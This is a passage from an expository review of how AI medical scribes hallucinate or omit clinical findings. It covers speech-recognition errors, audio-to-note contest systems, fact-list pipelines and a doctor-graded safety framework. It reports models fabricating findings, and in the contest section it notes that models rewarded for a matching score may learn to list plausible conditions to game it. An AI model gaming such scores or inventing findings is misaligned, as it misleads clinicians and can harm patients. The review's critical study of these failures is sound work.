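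The best-known evidence comes from Koenecke and colleagues (2024). They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, according to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. Consultations have such pauses, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's lungs.

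A 1% rate of invented text per clip means a higher rate per consultation. If software cuts a nine-minute visit into 18 half-minute clips, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention in the visit is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about one in six. The little evidence on whole conversations is in the same range. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports an invented sentence in 4 of 16 transcripts. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

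Whisper generates a transcript much as a language model generates a note, so when the audio contains no speech, what it writes depends on patterns from its training. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues gave Whisper sounds without any speech. The large version wrote something for 40.3% of them, often a filler, a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase typical of subtitles. Because the same phrases recurred, the team could compile a list of them for filtering transcripts.

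Other tests of the same version give much higher figures. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports invented text for 99.97% of a set of city noises, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a starting rate of 86.9% on its own test set. The rate depends on the kind of sound and its length, so no single figure describes the model. The highest figures also overstate the problem for clinical notes. More than half of the city noises produced only the word "so", which can't become a symptom, and only 8.5% of the inventions in that test were longer than five pieces of text.

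Recognisers can be built or adjusted to invent text less often. On the same city noises, a recogniser of a different design invented text for 13.5% of clips. It labels each short slice of sound with a word fragment or a blank, so writing nothing is an ordinary output. Aparin and colleagues adjusted signals inside Whisper as it ran and cut its rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, though it made slightly more errors on real speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that several newer recognisers still wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the system it proposes. None of these tests checked whether the invented text reached a clinical note, so how often it becomes a hallucinated finding is unknown.

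### How much of the damage reaches the note

Binici and colleagues had two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, summarise the PriMock57 consultations from each recogniser's transcripts and from human transcripts. They scored each summary against the reference note by concept F1, out of 100. In a further test, another language model tried to correct the machine transcripts before they were summarised. The arrows in the table show the score before and after this correction.

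| Transcript | Word error rate | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Whisper, large | 25% | 21.4 → 18.6 | 24.1 → 23.1 |
| Whisper, tiny | 44% | 19.9 → 12.7 | 21.9 → 19.8 |
| Wav2vec2 | 45% | 17.0 → 15.2 | 17.1 → 20.6 |

Llama-3-8B's score fell by 23% with the worst transcripts. The clean-up stage was meant only to remove errors, but it made the results worse in five of the six combinations. Binici and colleagues suggest that the clean-up model, also Llama-3-8B, was too small and may have introduced medical terms of its own. It also worked only from the transcript. If that said "doxepin", nothing in the text would show that the patient had said "digoxin" unless the drug came up again. A larger model would probably correct more of the obvious nonsense, but it would have the same trouble with a plausible wrong word.

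Yim and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with ACI-Bench. For some of their role-played visits, they had both a human and a machine transcript and gave each to the same writing model. With the machine transcripts, MEDCON, the medical-term score, fell from 46.1 to 42.6 on the first of three test sets but rose on the other two, from 43.4 to 45.2 and from 45.5 to 49.9. Each test set contained only eight such visits, and there is no reason for speech recognition errors to improve a note, so these differences are mostly noise.

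In a second comparison, people corrected the machine transcripts of 22 visits per test set, and MEDCON scores changed by less than one point each time. But the corrections dealt with places where the transcript conflicted with the note, such as "high flow nephrosis" for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. Correcting a few words cannot change an average over hundreds of words by much, even if one of the corrected words is the diagnosis. Yim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores weight every fact equally and that a single wrong medical fact can matter a great deal in practice.

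The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In *MEDSAGE*, summaries lost only 2% to 3% of their score with Whisper's large version, a drop that ACI-Bench's small test sets could not have detected. Most of the loss came from weaker recognisers. Recogniser quality therefore explains much of the difference between the studies, although word error rate measures that quality poorly. Tiny Whisper and Wav2vec2 had almost the same word error rate, but Llama-3-8B lost 10% of its score with one and 23% with the other.

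Sanni and colleagues' results suggest that overlap scores hide the remaining damage. Nine language models summarised the medical conversations, once from human transcripts and once from Whisper's. BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference by how similar their words are in meaning, hardly changed and for several models went up. The team also instructed a language model to judge each summary against the human transcript, checking for the diagnosis, the treatment plan, important symptoms and fabricated information, among other things. With Whisper's transcripts, its ratings fell from 69.4% to 64.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 69.4% to 62.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, while BERTScore rose for GPT-3.5 and stayed the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

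The judge's ratings are also imperfect evidence. The nine models lost about two points on average with the machine transcripts, but two of them did slightly better. There were only 20 medical conversations. The ratings also mix omissions with hallucinated findings, so a lower rating may only mean that the summary left more out.

Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, deliberately put errors into transcripts. Repetition in the conversation compensated for 38.6% of them. If the transcript has "doxepin" but the doctor says "and you're still on the digoxin?" a minute later, the writing model may still get the drug right. Errors that reversed a "no", or replaced a medical word with a similar-sounding one, were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them. A patient may mention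 her main complaint ten times but usually answers a routine question about chest pain or allergies only once, so an error in that answer is less likely to be corrected.

Training the writing model on faulty transcripts can help, as it did with the simulated speech errors in the Carnegie Mellon experiments. Binici and colleagues had a language model add realistic mishearings to 1,000 artificial conversations, then trained on a mixture of the clean and altered versions. Mistral-7B's score on machine transcripts, which measures shared medical terms rather than false findings, rose from 20.8 to 24.2, while training on the clean conversations alone lowered it to 16.8. The 24.2 is the best result from three mixtures, so it slightly overstates the benefit.

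### A contest without transcripts

A system that writes notes directly from audio has no transcription errors to pass on. In the 2026 Beyond Transcription Challenge (BeTraC), teams had to build systems that write SOAP notes this way. The rules on its website, *Beyond Transcription Challenge*, barred intermediate transcription at any stage, including in a model's written reasoning. Teams could use only models that anyone can download. The final size limits were 6 billion adjustable weights in the lightweight track and 36 billion in the heavyweight track.

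In such a model, an encoder turns the recording into a long series of lists of numbers, each describing a short stretch of sound. A second component converts those lists into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes them along with the instructions and writes the note as it would from a transcript.

This design can keep things that a transcript loses, such as a cough, but it also removes the transcript that a reviewer would check. If "reports chest pain" appears in the breathless woman's note, somebody has to go back to the recording, or transcribe it separately, to find out whether she said "no".

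Real consultations are confidential, so the organisers made artificial ones, as Labrak, Grünert and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization*. A language model wrote each conversation turn by turn from a description of a doctor and a patient, which included age, occupation, manner of speaking and one of 724 reasons for the visit. Speech software read out the text in cloned voices. The team then added pauses, interruptions, the echo of an examination room, door knocks, rustling paper and the distortion of a compressed recording. They produced 8,800 conversations, averaging nine minutes each.

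The recordings are easier to transcribe than real ones. Whisper's word error rate on them is 2% to 3%, a tenth of its rate on PriMock57. The conversations are also stilted, with turns averaging about 50 words for the doctor and 56 for the patient, compared with 19 and 12 in PriMock57. *Speech-to-SOAP* (Ugan, Retkowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from one of the competing teams, reports that in some recordings the synthetic speech differs greatly from the script. Since the reference notes came from the script, a faithful note of such a recording would lose marks.

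A language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, wrote the reference notes. Labrak and colleagues had found that even large models tended to write a fuller examination or follow-up plan than the conversation contained, so they had Kimi K2 first list the facts, each with a supporting quotation, and then write the note from that list without seeing the transcript. They report that about 1% of the claims in the resulting notes had no support, but they used Kimi K2 itself to check the claims.

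The organisers ranked entries by their own version of concept F1, which, like MEDCON, ignores whether a note affirms or denies a term.

### Training or audio

Before the contest, Labrak and colleagues tested four systems not trained for this task. Two were cascades with Qwen3-32B as the writing model. The other two were versions of Qwen3-Omni, a model of similar size from the same family that takes audio directly. Kimi K2 split each note into atomic claims (statements of a single fact) and checked them against the transcript. In the cascades' notes, 21% to 23% of the claims had no support in the transcript, compared with 99% to 100% in the audio models' notes. The audio models' notes still scored higher for structure, at 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for the cascades' notes.

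Olev and Alumäe (2026), in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, found one likely cause while looking for a model to enter in the contest. They asked several audio models to transcribe the recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni, an older model that served as the contest's baseline, transcribed only about the first five minutes. A model that processes only half of a consultation has to leave the rest of the note blank or make it up.

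After training, the order seemed to reverse. In *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) report that the larger audio-to-note system from the ASLP team at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China reached a concept F1 of 0.517, compared with 0.286 for a cascade of Whisper and Qwen3. They conclude that training a model directly on audio is considerably more effective than relying on a transcript.

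That does not follow from the two numbers, because only one of the systems was trained for the task. The ASLP team trained theirs on 1.41 million examples, including the contest's 7,200 training conversations with their reference notes, and then rewarded it for a high concept F1. The cascade had only an instruction to write a SOAP note. Before training, the team's two audio models scored 0.260 and 0.188, both below the cascade. Results from other teams help separate the effect of the training from that of the audio.

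| System | Input | Trained for the task | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Audio | No | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Audio | No | 0.260 |
| Whisper, then Qwen3 | Machine transcript | No | 0.286 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, shown two example notes | Correct transcript | No | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (ASLP) | Audio | Yes | 0.517 |
| Voxtral Small (Olev and Alumäe) | Audio | Yes | 0.571 |
| Voxtral Small (Olev and Alumäe) | Correct transcript | Yes | 0.576 |

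The last two rows give the fairest comparison of audio and transcripts. Olev and Alumäe trained Voxtral Small, an open model that accepts text and audio, on written transcripts. They then gave the trained model either the recording or the correct transcript of each conversation, and the transcript had an advantage of only 0.005. A real cascade's transcripts would contain a few speech recognition errors, which might erase that advantage. On clear recordings such as these, a trained model does about equally well with or without a transcript. Before training, Voxtral Small had scored 0.384 from audio.

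The fourth row, from Ugan and colleagues, suggests that some of that training teaches the style of the reference notes. The untrained text model scored 0.441 when given a template for the note and 0.479 when given two example notes, which is within 0.04 of the ASLP system. Two examples show a model which details the reference notes include and how they are worded, but they can't teach it much medicine. Concept F1 is higher when a note resembles the reference, so part of the gap between 0.286 and 0.517 probably reflects style.

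BeTraC did not settle whether cascades or systems that write directly from audio perform better, because cascades could not compete for a rank and nobody entered one with the same training. Its website described a plan to report the untrained cascade as an upper bound, but even the lowest-scoring entry in the lightweight track, at 0.362, beat the roughly 0.29 that Labrak and colleagues had measured for that cascade.

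### Well-formed notes with invented numbers

Dkhissi and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange also counted unsupported content, using automatic rules. They compared the baseline with three successive improvements. The last row shows results for their full system, which includes the component that condenses the recording into 96 units.

| Version | Concept F1 | Notes with valid structure | Unsupported claims | Notes with unsupported numbers |
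|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.26 | 47% | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| With decoding constraints | 0.28 | 98.5% | 9.4% | 60.0% |
| With task training as well | 0.47 | 100% | 1.3% | 15.5% |
| Full system | 0.51 | 99.8% | 0.4% | 7.5% |

Decoding constraints are rules about how a model picks its next piece of text, and they don't change the model itself. Here the system tracked 16 candidate versions of the note at once, capped the length, lowered the probability of pieces it had already used and never repeated a run of five pieces. Nearly every note then had a valid structure, and the repetition that had spoiled 13% of notes disappeared. But the share of notes with an unsupported number quadrupled. Concept F1 still rose slightly, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the change was an improvement.

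Dkhissi and colleagues do not explain the jump. One plausible reason is that a complete SOAP note has a place for blood pressure, pulse and temperature, which the disorderly notes often didn't reach. The ban on repetition may also have contributed. If nobody measured anything, the right entry under several headings is some form of "not recorded", but the constraints make a phrase less likely each time the model uses it. The constraints changed the note's form but gave the model no more information about the visit. Only training brought the invented numbers back down, and the added component then halved them.

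The counting rules are based on matching words in the conversation and the reference note, which produces both false alarms and missed errors. A note that turns "a year and a half" into "18 months" could fail the check although it is correct. A wrong number can pass if it occurs elsewhere in the conversation. For example, if the breathless woman's note gave her age as 88, the error would pass because the doctor says "eighty-eight" when talking about her pulse.

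Counting a claim as supported when it matches the reference note causes a subtler bias. Training teaches a model the wording of the reference notes, so its sentences will match them more often even if they are no more accurate. This could explain part of the fall in unsupported claims from 9.4% to 1.3%. The bias matters less for numbers, which have fewer synonyms, and it cannot explain the jump to 60%, which happened before any training.

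The condensing component seemed to help most with bad recordings. On nine conversations with degraded speech, concept F1 dropped from 0.47 to 0.31 for the trained version without it, but only from 0.51 to 0.48 for the full system. Nine conversations is a small sample, but degraded speech leaves a model with the most gaps to fill.

### What the judge found in the winning notes

Dkhissi and colleagues came fourth in the lightweight track. Olev and Alumäe won both tracks, with scores of 0.543 and 0.563. Like the ASLP team, they had rewarded their models for concept F1, which could teach a model to list plausible conditions because some might match the reference. There is slight evidence of this in the ASLP team's larger system. After the reward stage, it matched more of the reference's terms, but the share of its own terms that appeared in the reference fell from 50% to 47%. Zhang, Shao and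 colleagues present the reward as a way to reduce hallucinations but did not count them.

The organisers had a model judge check the atomic claims in the winning systems' notes against the correct transcripts. In the heavyweight winner's notes, 0.08% of claims had no support and 0.16% contradicted the conversation. At 50 claims per note, that is about one such claim in every eight notes. The judge was a different model from the one that produced the 21% to 23% figures for the untrained cascades, so the two results are not directly comparable. Both also come from artificial speech that Whisper transcribes almost perfectly.

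Across 21 submissions, systems with a higher concept F1 tended to have fewer unsupported claims, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). This supports using the score to rank finished systems, but it is less reliable for judging the effect of a single change to a system, as the Orange team's decoding constraints showed.

Performance on synthetic speech did not always carry over to real voices. On 272 recorded interviews with people acting as patients, the heavyweight winner's score fell by less than 0.01, while the score of Olev and Alumäe's lightweight system fell from 0.543 to 0.505. They suspect the larger model held up better because it was trained on text and so could not adapt to the quirks of synthetic speech. The difference in size could also be responsible. Ugan and colleagues submitted two systems with almost identical development scores, 0.499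 and 0.497. On three realistic recordings the organisers made for the contest, one scored 0.486 and the other 0.281.

Olev and Alumäe also tried adding a stage inside the lightweight model by training a second version to write a table of medical facts, each with a short excerpt from the conversation, before writing the note. Its notes had more unsupported claims than those of the version without the table (0.39% compared with 0.25%) and more contradictions (0.40% compared with 0.27%). The table may not be the cause, because the version with the table was trained on transcripts and the other on audio.

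## Listing the medical facts first, then summarising

The table of facts that Olev and Alumäe added to their contest system had a predecessor in MEDSUM-ENT, a pipeline that lists the symptoms and conditions in a consultation before summarising it. Nair, Schumacher and Kannan of Curai Health, a telehealth company, built the pipeline on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and describe it in *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue* (2023). The doctors and patients typed their messages, so speech recognition could not introduce errors.

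GPT-3 first reads the patient's opening message, then each exchange of one doctor turn and one patient turn. It lists the symptoms and conditions it finds and marks each one present, absent or unknown. "Unknown" is meant only for when the patient is unsure. GPT-3 then rechecks the unknowns against the whole conversation and deletes those that a later answer settled. Finally, it receives the full dialogue and the three lists, and writes a summary with separate sections for what is present, absent and unknown, and for medical history.

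Unlike Cluster2Sent's writing model, which received only a few selected turns, MEDSUM-ENT's last stage receives the whole dialogue along with the lists. If a list is wrong, the model can still find the correct information in the dialogue.

In one published example, a woman with a suspected urinary infection was unsure whether her belly hurt, but later confirmed pain in her lower belly. She denied pain in her side, which can be a sign of a kidney infection. When GPT-3 summarised the chat from a single prompt, it recorded abdominal pain as unknown and side pain as present. The pipeline, which listed the medical facts before summarising, reported the abdominal pain correctly but did not mention the side pain.

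### What the lists improved

Nair and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 consultations. GPT-3 extracted the medical terms from each section of a summary and compared them with those in a reference summary. An earlier GPT-3 model had drafted the reference summaries, and doctors had corrected them. The scores are F1 values out of 100.

| Version | Present | Absent | Unknown | Medical history | Average |
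|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 72.9 | 71.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 58.5 |
| Pipeline, unknowns not revisited | 72.1 | 69.4 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
| Same pipeline, unknowns revisited (best version) | 72.2 | 70.9 | 55.8 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| Pipeline version that doctors reviewed | 71.8 | 70.2 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 58.7 |

Listing the facts did not by itself improve the average score. The whole gain came from having GPT-3 revisit the unknowns, which raised the score for that section from 46.4 to 55.8. The sections for present and absent symptoms, where a mistake can turn a denied symptom into a reported one, did not improve in any version.

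The score of 62.3 is also the highest among seven versions, each run once, and two of the seven scored below the single prompt. The medical history score rose by 4.6 points between the second and third rows even though the extra step edits only the list of unknowns, so some of that rise may be due to chance.

Four doctors then compared summaries of 50 consultations and preferred the pipeline's in 66% of cases. They could consider style and readability as well as accuracy. They also judged that 28% of the pipeline's summaries contained incorrect information that could harm the patient if another clinician acted on it. Typical errors were recording a symptom as absent when the patient had it and missing a drug allergy.

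Nair and colleagues did not ask the harm question about the single-prompt summaries, so we don't know whether the pipeline made dangerous errors more or less common. The doctors also did not read the best version of the pipeline. The automatic score of the version they read was only 0.2 points above the single prompt's, so the score barely reflected whatever the doctors liked about it.

### Following one allergy through the stages

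Suppose a doctor asks a man with a sore throat about allergies, and he says, "Penicillin, maybe? I'm not sure." Twenty turns later the doctor asks what happened when he took it as a boy, and he answers, "I came out in hives and they had to stop it." The summary should now list a penicillin allergy.

| Stage | If it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction from the first exchange | Penicillin allergy: unknown | The model lists nothing |
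| Extraction from the later exchange | Penicillin allergy: present | The model lists only "hives", because neither turn names the drug |
| Revisiting the unknowns | The model deletes the old "unknown" entry | The model deletes the only entry that mentions penicillin |
| Writing the summary | The allergy appears under medical history | The summary reports hives as a current symptom and no allergy |

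The failure in the third row can happen even when the model reasons correctly. Given the whole conversation, the model can delete the allergy from the unknowns because it is no longer in doubt. But this step returns only a cleaned list of unknowns, so it cannot add the allergy to the list of present conditions. If the second extraction missed it, penicillin is now missing from all three lists.

The last stage can correct this because it also receives the dialogue. The model is instructed to add important details from the conversation and to leave out listed items that are clinically inaccurate. However, to find the allergy, it must connect two remarks twenty turns apart, whereas the listed items only need sorting into sections. If the model relies on the lists, it will repeat their mistakes.

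The pipeline could also wrongly record that the man has no drug allergies. If he had first answered "no, nothing" and then mentioned penicillin, the extraction step would have marked them absent, and no later step checks that list again. The last stage might then receive both the denial and the penicillin allergy, or only the denial.

In a similar published example, a man with asthma confirmed that his cough brought up phlegm or mucus, but the pipeline's summary listed phlegm among his symptoms and mucus among the things he did not have. The lists don't cause every such error. The woman with the urinary infection said "No" when asked about a foul smell, and both the pipeline and the single prompt recorded that she was unsure.

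### Replacing the transcript or adding to it

Some later systems write the note from the list alone. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Corti, which sells AI scribe technology. During the consultation, one model drafts facts from the latest stretch of transcript, a second checks each fact against that stretch, and a third rewrites the facts that fail the check. The clinician can correct the list as it grows. When the visit ends, a language model writes the note from the facts, without access to the transcript.

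A clinician can check a short list of facts more easily than a transcript. The list is the writing model's only source, so a fact the clinician deletes stays out of the note, but any errors or omissions the clinician misses can carry over into it.

On the 57 mock consultations in PriMock57, a model judge rated 97.1% of the statements in notes written from the transcript as supported by the conversation, compared with 92.2% in notes written from the listed facts. Writing from the facts slightly increased completeness, from 80.2% to 81.4%, and the share of the note that matched the clinician's own, from 85.1% to 87.8%.

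Hansen and colleagues treat the loss as acceptable, pointing out that the clinicians' notes also scored 92.2% for support. The comparison is weak because clinicians' notes include examination findings that were not spoken aloud, whereas a model working from a list of spoken facts has no such source for its additions. Part of the drop may come from the judge, which could be less reliable at matching condensed sentences to the conversation.

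The team also simulated a clinician correcting the list by removing every fact that had no counterpart in the clinician's note, an average of 6.3 per consultation. Support rose to 94.6%, still below that of notes written directly from the transcript. When they also added the facts the list had missed, completeness reached 93.1%. They acknowledge that this test is circular, because they used the same clinician's note to correct the list and to score the result.

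*KOSMOS* (Henry and Gong, 2026) compared replacing and supplementing. Its intermediate output is a knowledge graph, which stores each medical item as a node with details such as dose or date, links related nodes and records which conversation turns support them. GPT-5.2 built the graphs and wrote notes for 120 ACI-Bench visits under different conditions. GPT-4o then checked the claims in each note against the conversation.

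| What the writing model received | Claims without support | Reference-note claims recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.58% | 81.5% |
| Graph only | 2.56% | 76.7% |
| Transcript and nodes | 0.41% | 1 to 2 points above transcript only |

Writing from the graph alone more than quadrupled the rate of unsupported content, although Henry and Gong had predicted a reduction. The notes also left out more. Henry and Gong suggest that the graph had lost qualifiers and cues about who said what. A node for "chest pain", for instance, may not show that the pain came only before a fall last year.

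Adding the nodes to the transcript gave the lowest rate, but the improvement over the transcript alone was not statistically significant. At 40 claims per note, the most the test extracted, the difference would be about eight claims across all 120 notes. The citations improved more clearly. The cited turns fully supported 91% to 92% of sentences with the transcript plus the graph or its nodes, compared with 89% with the transcript alone. This could help a clinician check the note.

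A better model made far more difference than the graph. GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 4.37% when given the transcript and the same prompt as GPT-5.2.

Some safeguards in *KOSMOS* would help the man with the sore throat. Before extracting anything, GPT-5.2 replaces pronouns in the transcript with the things they refer to, so "when you took it" should become "when you took penicillin". The instructions for the full graph also tell the writing model to follow the transcript if it conflicts with the graph. However, Henry and Gong did not measure how often the graph was wrong, so it is unclear how many conflicts the model had to resolve.

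### Atomic facts with supporting quotations

*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for writing notes in Thai. A single prompt has the model break the conversation into atomic facts, each with a short piece of supporting evidence from the transcript. The model then assigns each fact one of six levels of clinical importance. Immediately afterwards, it writes the SOAP note with both the transcript and the list of facts in view.

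Two of the rules apply to the penicillin example. A fact mentioned several times should appear once, in its most complete form, and drug allergies belong to a category that the record must include, whatever the patient's complaint. The model also lists facts from the whole conversation rather than one exchange at a time, so it can work out what the word "it" refers to.

The team compared this prompt with a standard one and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step in free text. The table shows results for 44 real clinic visits with human transcripts. A model judge counted a statement as unsupported if the conversation failed to support any clinically meaningful part of it. Completeness is the share of reference facts that the note contained.

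| Model | Prompt | Unsupported statements | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 7.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Chain of thought | 6.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | ASCRIBE | 1.7% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 13.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chain of thought | 15.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ASCRIBE | 10.8% | 58.4% |

Here, listing the facts first was associated with fewer hallucinated findings and fewer omissions. Both models also improved on both measures in a second set of 50 visits. This is the best evidence so far that listing facts first can make a note more faithful.

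However, the list may not explain all of the improvement. The standard prompt includes only the warning "Do not invent details", while the ASCRIBE prompt also forbids new information and clinical interpretation, and requires a listed fact behind every statement in the note. A fairer baseline would have included those warnings without the list. The scoring could also favour ASCRIBE if its notes contain shorter statements, because a long statement fails when any part of it is wrong.

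The benefit also depended on the model. With Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, the ASCRIBE prompt raised completeness on the 44 visits from 42.5% to 46.6%, but it also raised unsupported statements from 12.3% to 13.0%. Kalavantavanich and colleagues then trained this model with rewards for the finished note and for the facts and importance levels in its list. This resulted in 10.6% unsupported statements, compared with 11.7% when training rewarded only the note. The two measures in the table were also among the training rewards, so the trained models' scores may overstate the quality of their notes.

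The completeness score can give credit to a note that contradicts itself. In one example, a factory worker with dizziness and a headache said that his arms and legs had normal strength. The trained model wrote in one part of its note that his limbs did not have normal strength and in another that they did. Weakness alongside those symptoms could suggest a stroke, yet the judge credited the note with recording normal strength. It gave no credit to a note from Gemini that recorded that the patient denied limb weakness.

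The assessment in Gemini's note from the ASCRIBE prompt lists chemical exposure as the probable cause of the worker's symptoms. The worker suggested this himself, but the doctor never gives a diagnosis in the transcript. In the chain-of-thought note, the assessment is blank.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues also replaced the human transcripts with the output of a speech recogniser that had a word error rate of 29%. Every model's notes became less complete and less well supported. ASCRIBE still gave the large models their best support scores. Among the trained small models, support was 72.7% with the ASCRIBE rewards and 65.1% to 69.9% with rewards that covered only the note. These models had scored between 85% and 90% with human transcripts.

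Asking for evidence cannot solve this problem, because the model takes the evidence from the same faulty transcript.

### Using the graph as a checklist

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, listed the facts after drafting the note instead of before. A language model first drafts the note from the transcript alone. A model then builds a graph of the conversation using the extraction prompt from *KOSMOS*, and software looks for items in the graph that the draft lacks. A revising model receives the draft and the missing items, each with up to two supporting turns from the conversation, and must add every item that those turns support.

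Hossain and colleagues designed this method to reduce omissions, and it did. They tested it on 45 rehabilitation sessions and 40 ACI-Bench visits and compared the results with each model's unrevised draft. The share of the clinician's claims included in the note rose in every condition, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points. For GPT-5 Pro on the rehabilitation sessions, it rose from 43.4% to 46.6%.

The revising model recovered more of the therapist's medical terms when it received the missing items than when it received the full transcript, so rereading the conversation does not fully explain the gain. The improvement was mostly in claims that the conversation supported. About half of what the therapists wrote, such as how well a patient walked, was never said aloud, and the method recovered little of it.

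However, the revisions added 4,703 claims to the rehabilitation notes from three of the models, and a model judge found that the transcript supported 75.0% of them. That leaves nearly 1,200 unsupported claims, or about nine per note. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the method recovers about one of the clinician's claims per note. Most of the other additions were true to the conversation, but the therapist had not thought them worth writing down.

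Some of the nine may be mistakes by the judge, which had to check each claim against a long transcript. Hossain and colleagues could not separate these mistakes from real fabrications and distortions. But the method only adds text, so it cannot remove a hallucinated finding from the draft.

On the rehabilitation sessions, the share of the generated note's claims that also appeared in the therapist's note (precision) fell from 26.3% to 22.0% on average. F1 fell from 26.8 to 25.4 because the loss of precision outweighed the gain in completeness. Hossain and colleagues attribute this mainly to the therapists' notes being very short, so that any longer note scores lower against them. This explanation is reasonable for added claims that the conversation supports.

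The software takes only the first two turns that mention an item as support, so it can also miss what a patient clarifies later. If the man with the sore throat had mentioned penicillin twice, each time with uncertainty, before describing the hives, the revising model would have received only those two remarks.

For now, Hossain and colleagues advise against deleting additions just because the graph does not support them. Their graphs contained only 8% to 15% of the medical concepts in the therapists' notes, so such a filter would delete many correct findings.

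## Eighteen versions of one note-writing system, checked by doctors

Most tests of fact lists and graphs used a language model to judge the notes, but Tortus, a London company that sells an AI scribe, paid doctors to do it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which doctors checked 12,999 note sentences against the original conversations. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts before writing the note and hallucinated six times as many findings as it did with a similar single-step prompt.

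Each of the 18 experiments produced 25 notes, nearly always from the same 25 mock consultations in PriMock57. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each.

### How the doctors marked the notes

Tortus recruited 50 doctors, trained them and paid them £5 per note. Two doctors read each note in software that highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. They marked a note sentence as hallucinated if they found no evidence for it in the transcript. Then they went through the transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentence missing from the note as omitted. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Asgari and colleagues do not report how often the two doctors agreed. That figure would have been useful because annotators often disagree about what counts as unsupported.

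The doctors sorted the 191 hallucinated sentences into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information with no evidence in the transcript | An urgent referral to the emergency department | 82 |
| Negation | Denial of a clinically relevant fact | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who felt tired and hot | 56 |
| Contextual | Separate topics mixed up | A missed dose that belonged to the current problem, listed as past medical history | 33 |
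| Causality | A cause that nobody gave | Chest pain "possibly stress related" | 20 |

In the terms used so far, negations and contextual errors are distortions, and an invented cause is usually a fabrication. These categories can overlap. Asgari and colleagues use one sentence, about a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking", to illustrate both fabrication and causality. The reviewer commented that the assessment was accurate but nobody had stated it. It still counted as a hallucination, though Augnito's more tolerant scale would probably have accepted it as a reasonable inference.

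### Major errors and the risk grid

The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. They graded 84 of the 191 hallucinated sentences as major (44%), compared with 286 of the 1,712 omitted sentences (17%). One major omission was that a man consulting about chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day. Another was a doctor's instruction to call back immediately if a pregnancy test was positive.

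Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions could still do more harm in total.

The team then scored the major errors by how often they occur and how badly they could hurt someone, using a grid adapted from safety standards for medical devices. Tortus's *CREOLA*, a company article about the study, explains that the scoring assumes the worst case, in which no clinician corrects the note and the next clinician acts on it. A preprint of the study, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, gives the scores.

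| Share of notes with the error | Minor harm | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In this grid, "major" harm includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" harm includes the deaths of several. If a scribe omits a penicillin allergy from 1 note in 25 and the worst result is one death, the likelihood is low and the harm is major, so the score is 3. If the scribe omits it from 5 notes in 25, the likelihood is medium, but the score is still 3.

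Twenty-five notes are also too few to place a rare error on the grid, because a single occurrence is already 4% of the notes. An error that affects 10% of notes in the long run would be missing from a sample of 25 about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07), so a dangerous fault could easily look very unlikely or go unnoticed.

### What changed between versions

A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes, with fixed settings. The prompt, the format of the note and the number of steps varied.

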